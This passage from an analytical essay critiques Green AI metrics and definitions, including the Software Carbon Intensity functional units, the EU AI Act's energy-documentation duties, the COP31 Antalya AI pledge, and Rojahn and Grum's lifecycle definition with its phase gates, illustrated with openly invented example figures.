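The Green Software Foundation's *Software Carbon Intensity for AI and EU AI Act Environmental Compliance* (2026) lists the functional units that the specification also sets. For consumers, they include grams of CO2e per token for a language model, per image for an image generator and per completed workflow for an agent. Providers can choose among emissions per floating-point operation, per training token and per parameter.

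The provider units have a serious flaw, because each one can reward a team for increasing the number it divides by. The foundation presents emissions per parameter as a measure of how compact a model's design is. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Training emissions | Parameters | Emissions per billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 390 kg | 5 billion | 78 kg |
| Medium | 520 kg | 10 billion | 52 kg |
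| Large | 780 kg | 30 billion | 26 kg |

The large model emits twice as much as the small one and gets a score three times as good. Dividing by training tokens causes a similar problem. A team that selects its data well enough to train on half as much text may halve its emissions, but its score stays the same because it has halved the tokens too. Emissions per operation also don't improve when a model needs fewer operations, which was the aim of the 2019 proposal. These units are useful for comparing data centres or chips doing the same work. None of them measures how good the finished model is, so they can't support a claim of the same performance with lower emissions.

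The consumer units are better, but emissions per token favour models that give long answers and would hide most of the gap between Qwen 3's chat replies and its answers to hard science questions. Emissions per completed task would show the full difference.

The Green Software Foundation admits that manufacturers seldom publish the data needed for M and that companies report their own scores with no independent check. Experience with the method is still limited. The foundation describes a bootcamp in which organisations applied it to four uses of AI, some as providers and some as consumers. An engineer from the software company AVEVA said at the bootcamp that the method had turned an abstract goal into a practical engineering problem.

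### What the EU's AI Act counts

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mainly by the risk it poses to people, and it has been in force since August 2024. It contains four main provisions on the environment, which the Green Software Foundation summarised in February 2026:

| Provision | What it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Recital 27 | AI should be sustainable and environmentally friendly | Guidance on interpreting the Act |
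| Annex XI | Providers of general-purpose models must document the model's known or estimated energy consumption | Binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Article 40 | Standards bodies are to write standards for cutting energy and other resource use over the lifecycle | Companies may choose whether to follow the standards |
| Article 95 | Codes of conduct may include assessing and reducing environmental impact | Voluntary |

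The Annex XI duty has applied to new general-purpose models, such as the ones behind chatbots, since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission gained the power to inspect models and fine their providers on 2 August 2026, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). A provider that has released a model since August 2025 must therefore have an energy figure ready if the Commission asks for it.

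That figure covers much less than any of the recent definitions of Green AI, because it includes energy but not carbon, water or hardware manufacture. Only the authorities see it. There is no set method for calculating it, so someone documenting the hypothetical run could presumably enter either 1,000 kWh for the servers or 1,200 kWh for the whole facility.

Providers that use the code of practice to comply are asked to report the energy used in training and, where applicable, in inference. They can leave the figure out if their computing or hardware supplier hasn't given them critical information. This is fair to a small company that rents its chips, but it weakens the supplier's incentive to measure, since the customer can comply without the data.

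The foundation has an interest in finding gaps in the Act because it promotes its own metric, but it lists good reasons for counting only energy. Inspectors can check kilowatt-hours more easily than carbon, energy figures from different countries are comparable, and using less electricity saves money and eases the strain on the grid whatever the power source. Requiring carbon figures would also mean deciding which carbon-intensity database to use and how often to update it. Keeping the figures secret is harder to defend, because it prevents customers and researchers from using them to compare models.

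The Act also counts operations, but as a rough measure of what a model can do. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, about 32 times as many as GPT-3, may count as a "systemic risk" and come under stricter rules, regardless of its efficiency.

The Commission has to report on the Article 40 standards by August 2028 and may propose binding measures if they prove inadequate. Until then, the Act requires a record of energy use but sets no limit on it.

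### ISO's list and the Antalya pledge

In July 2025, ISO and the IEC published a broader account of AI's impacts, *Environmental sustainability aspects of AI systems*. Its abstract mentions carbon, pollution, waste, transport, location and how heavily a system uses its equipment. The document covers the whole life cycle and lists "potential metrics" for it. Like the foundation's committee, ISO and the IEC leave out AI's potential to improve environmental, social or economic outcomes. The document is a technical report, so it sets no requirements.

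Governments took the opposite approach to scope at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Türkiye, in November 2026. The COP31 Presidency's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge* covers both AI's footprint and AI as a climate tool. Signatories declare that they want AI to be "sustainably powered, efficiently designed, transparently measured and available to all". They agree to act in four areas:

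- clean power and sustainable infrastructure for AI
- responsible design, management and purchasing over AI's lifecycle
- assessment and reporting of environmental impacts
- money, computing power and skills for using AI on climate problems, especially in developing countries

The pledge comes close to defining Green AI, although it doesn't use the term. The phrase "available to all" also returns to the 2019 aim of inclusion, but applies it to countries instead of students with laptops.

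The Turkish presidency and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, launched the pledge jointly. ITU's press release (2026) describes signatories as committing to "measurable actions", but the pledge itself calls its objectives voluntary and non-prescriptive and creates no new obligations. Each area comes with examples rather than requirements, and governments choose from an annex of optional extras. These include progressively asking AI providers to disclose their energy use and environmental impact, and training people in AI skills. A government could therefore sign the pledge and choose only the training, without asking any company to disclose its figures.

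On launch day, the pledge had 80 endorsements and 271 commitments, according to *COP31 Enters Decisive Week As Climate Talks Face Political Test* (2026), a UN News report carried by allAfrica, but these figures don't show how many of the commitments involve disclosure. The World Resources Institute's *Antalya AI Pledge Must Turn Climate Ambition into Accountability* (2026), published when the pledge's text came out in October, calls for accountability. Signatories are due to review their collective progress at each annual conference until 2030.

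At the launch, the UN's climate chief, Simon Stiell, proposed a tougher test, that "AI's benefits must outweigh its growing costs," according to Sustainability Online's *Framework launched at COP31 to 'make AI part of the climate solution'* (2026). Applying this test would require estimating what would have happened without the AI, and the pledge includes no method for that.

The pledge refers signatories to 2026 ITU guidelines for measuring the footprint, not to SCI or the ISO/IEC report. Companies can now choose among several recognised methods, so two companies can each follow one properly and still publish figures that aren't comparable.

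### Rojahn and Grum's review

Rojahn and Grum, information-systems researchers at the University of Potsdam, tried to bring the academic definitions together in November 2025. They found 1,679 records in three databases and 16 in other sources. After removing duplicates and applying basic filters, they screened 757 by title and abstract and read 98 in full. They dropped two of those and added seven found through citations, for a total of 103.

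Only about six of the nine explicit definitions in their table are independent. Three entries come from Schwartz and colleagues' work: the first is the 2020 version of their definition, Xu and colleagues' entry, about novel results "without increasing computational cost", closely follows their 2019 preprint, and Patterson and colleagues' entry is a one-line summary of what they wanted. Another entry, from a 2023 paper by Chen and colleagues, is a finding and not a definition: that research has shown a "critical need" to consider environmental impacts. Together with the twenty or so papers that repeat or apply Schwartz's framing, this overlap suggests that most of the field has worked from a single source.

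Rojahn and Grum also label early definitions in a way that makes them look more environmental than they were. They class the 2020 wording under energy consumption and carbon footprint, although it mentions only computational cost.

Some definitions are missing from the table. Rojahn and Grum describe three groups of search terms, covering industrial settings, emissions and energy, and AI. A paper that defined Green AI without discussing industry could be found only through citations, which may be why the table omits the 2024 definitions by Clemm and Wimalawarne and by Cruz and colleagues. Rojahn and Grum also excluded anything not in English and grey literature, meaning documents such as white papers and blogs that haven't been through academic peer review. These exclusions are normal in a systematic review and keep out a lot of marketing, but they also leave out the Green Software Foundation's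 definition and AFNOR's definition of frugal AI, which companies and public buyers are more likely to use than anything in a journal.

The exclusion leaves out evidence that would strengthen Rojahn and Grum's case. They argue that the field lacks a calibrated, lifecycle-wide standard for AI that unifies energy, carbon and water. This was true in 2025, since SCI covers only carbon and the ISO/IEC report only suggests metrics. But their review doesn't mention that an industry group had already agreed on a lifecycle definition centred on standard measurement. That definition has much the same scope as theirs, even though the two groups have different interests.

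### A definition with evidence built in

Rojahn and Grum's own definition describes Green AI as a "state of best AI system realization" that minimizes an AI system's negative environmental impacts and maximizes its positive ones, within declared boundaries and over the whole lifecycle. The negative impacts include energy use, greenhouse gas emissions, and the use of water and materials. Under this definition, developers must judge the result against published targets, with measured or calibrated evidence, stated uncertainty and open rules for trade-offs.

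The explanation after the definition is more useful than the definition itself. It requires teams to state which equipment and phases they count, where their carbon factors come from and how they divided up shared hardware. They can use meters or estimation software checked against meters, and can use a stand-in such as FPO only if it has been checked in the same way. They must also choose a functional unit, such as one task at a set accuracy and speed, and compare the system with its predecessor, the best available alternative or a method without AI.

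OpenAI's figure for a ChatGPT prompt would fail these rules because it has no stated boundary. Google's figure for a Gemini prompt could support a claim about using the model but not one about its whole lifecycle.

To put the definition into practice, Rojahn and Grum divide the lifecycle into five phases and 33 tasks. Each phase is followed by a gate with two checks. The *Phase Completion Criteria* require the team to have finished every mandatory task. If it has, the gate applies the *Performance-Environmental Thresholds*, which limit impacts such as energy, carbon and water and set minimum standards for qualities such as accuracy and speed.

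The gates are part of a plan-do-check-act cycle, a routine borrowed from quality management:

1. **Plan:** the team sets the tasks and thresholds for the phase.
2. **Do:** it carries out the tasks and records performance, energy and carbon.
3. **Check:** it compares the records with the criteria at the gate.
4. **Act:** if the phase fails, the team changes something and repeats it. It can *adapt* external conditions, for instance by moving to a cleaner grid, or *adjust* the system itself, for instance by shrinking the model.

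In their worked example, a model may use at most 0.50 joules and 100 milliseconds per answer. The model takes 95 milliseconds but uses 0.78 joules, so it fails. Storing the model's numbers with fewer digits cuts the energy to 0.48 joules and raises the time to 97 milliseconds, so the model passes.

The example must be about a very small model, since a median Gemini prompt uses about 860 joules. It also sets no accuracy threshold. Storing fewer digits can make a model less accurate, so a team that followed the example exactly could pass the gate with a worse model.

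### Testing the definition

The gates and the definition are different tests. Suppose the team with the invented training run sets a limit of 300 kg of CO2e, including hardware, and a minimum accuracy of 90%, which every version reaches.

| Version of the run | CO2e | Passes the gate? | Lowest impact of the four? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run at site P | 520 kg | No | No |
| Half the electricity, at site P | 280 kg | Yes | No |
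| Original run at site Q | 100 kg | Yes | No |
| Half the electricity, at site Q | 70 kg | Yes | Yes |

Three of the four versions pass the gate, but only the last could count as the minimum that the definition requires, and only among these four, because nobody can show that no better version exists. The gate is the more practical test, but it depends on the limit. With a limit of 600 kg, the original run would have passed unchanged. Publishing the limit helps because outsiders can see if it is lax. The rule would be stronger if teams had to publish the limit before they knew the result.

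A deeper problem with requiring both the least harm and the greatest benefit is that one program may not offer both. Suppose a small program for controlling an office's heating has a footprint of 100 kg and saves 1,500 kg a year, while a larger one has a footprint of 900 kg and saves 2,000 kg a year. Neither meets both requirements. The team can subtract each program's footprint from its savings, and the small program comes out ahead in the first year, by 1,400 kg to 1,100 kg. But if the benefit is faster work or the harm includes water, the team must first decide how much each is worth. Rojahn and Grum require each team to publish its trade-off rules but don't supply weights, so two teams could both comply and reach opposite verdicts on the same pair of programs.

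The "positive environmental impacts" they list, such as faster work and lower production costs, make this worse because none of them is in itself a change to the environment. The international standard ISO 14001 defines an environmental impact as such a change, whether adverse or beneficial, according to a glossary from the Sustainable AI Coalition.

The list also includes better conditions for workers, and the definition ends by requiring respect for economic, social and governmental constraints. Both contradict Rojahn and Grum's aim of keeping Green AI "an ecologically delimited concept".

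Most of these difficulties would go away if the team treated speed, quality and cost as performance, set a minimum for it, and then aimed for the lowest environmental impact that meets that minimum. This would apply the older "same performance, lower cost" test to several impacts across the whole lifecycle. The team would still need to estimate benefits outside the system separately and set a weight or limit for each impact in case they conflict. The gates already work roughly this way, with environmental limits next to performance standards, so the procedure is more coherent than the definition it is meant to implement.

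### Who can afford to comply

The first gate is the hardest for a small team to pass. Its mandatory tasks include responsible sourcing of raw materials, low-impact manufacturing, green logistics and a transparent supply chain. A university group that rents eight GPUs for a month controls none of these and probably can't find out much about them.

Rojahn and Grum checked 43 of the papers against the 33 tasks. They counted a task as covered only if the paper gave a concrete method, a figure with units or a procedure that others could repeat. On average, a paper covered only about nine tasks.

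| Phase | Average share of its tasks that a paper covered |
|---|---|
| Choosing hardware and infrastructure | 36.7% |
| Developing the model | 24.0% |
| Running the model | 39.5% |
| Maintenance and administration | 22.1% |
| End of life and reuse | 17.1% |

Of the 43 papers, 36 covered energy use in inference, only eight covered checking whether a method without AI would be enough, and none covered responsible sourcing of materials. A team that took the first gate literally would have to complete a task for which the reviewed papers offer no working method.

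Measurement and disclosure also have to be worth the effort. At $100 of damage per tonne, the invented run's 520 kg of CO2e does about $52 of harm. Documenting boundaries, calibrating an estimator and calculating uncertainty would take someone several days and cost far more than that. Mistral Large 2's 20,400 tonnes do about $2 million of harm at the same rate, so even a full audit would be a small expense by comparison. If the same requirements applied to both, the companies with the largest footprints could get the "green" label most easily, and the paperwork could shut out the undergraduate with a laptop described in the 2019 proposal.

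A lighter requirement for small projects would avoid this. The Green Software Foundation designed SCI so that people without much training can calculate a score at no cost, using estimates when measurements aren't available. A student could report the formula's four terms, the boundary and the measuring tool in a few lines, which would give readers most of what they need to check a small claim. Full lifecycle accounts, published limits and outside review make more sense for a company that trains models for millions of users.

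Such companies could gain a lot from auditable figures. The 88-fold overestimate for Google's architecture search went uncorrected for two years because the company hadn't published its data. Under Rojahn and Grum's rules, Google would have had to publish the boundary, the energy and the carbon factor along with the result.

But someone still has to audit the figures. SCI has no independent verification, the EU's inspectors see only energy documentation, and Rojahn and Grum don't say who would check whether a team had passed its gates. A company could publish every threshold and reading and still miscalibrate a sensor, or measure at favourable hours, without anyone noticing.

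No one has shown that the gates reduce emissions, either. Rojahn and Grum confirmed that their process diagrams contain no dead ends and that the phases match the stages of a life cycle assessment. They plan to test the process on industrial training pipelines and on cloud services that answer users' requests. Both are large operations, so the trials could show whether the gates save energy there, but not how much of a burden they would be for a three-person laboratory.
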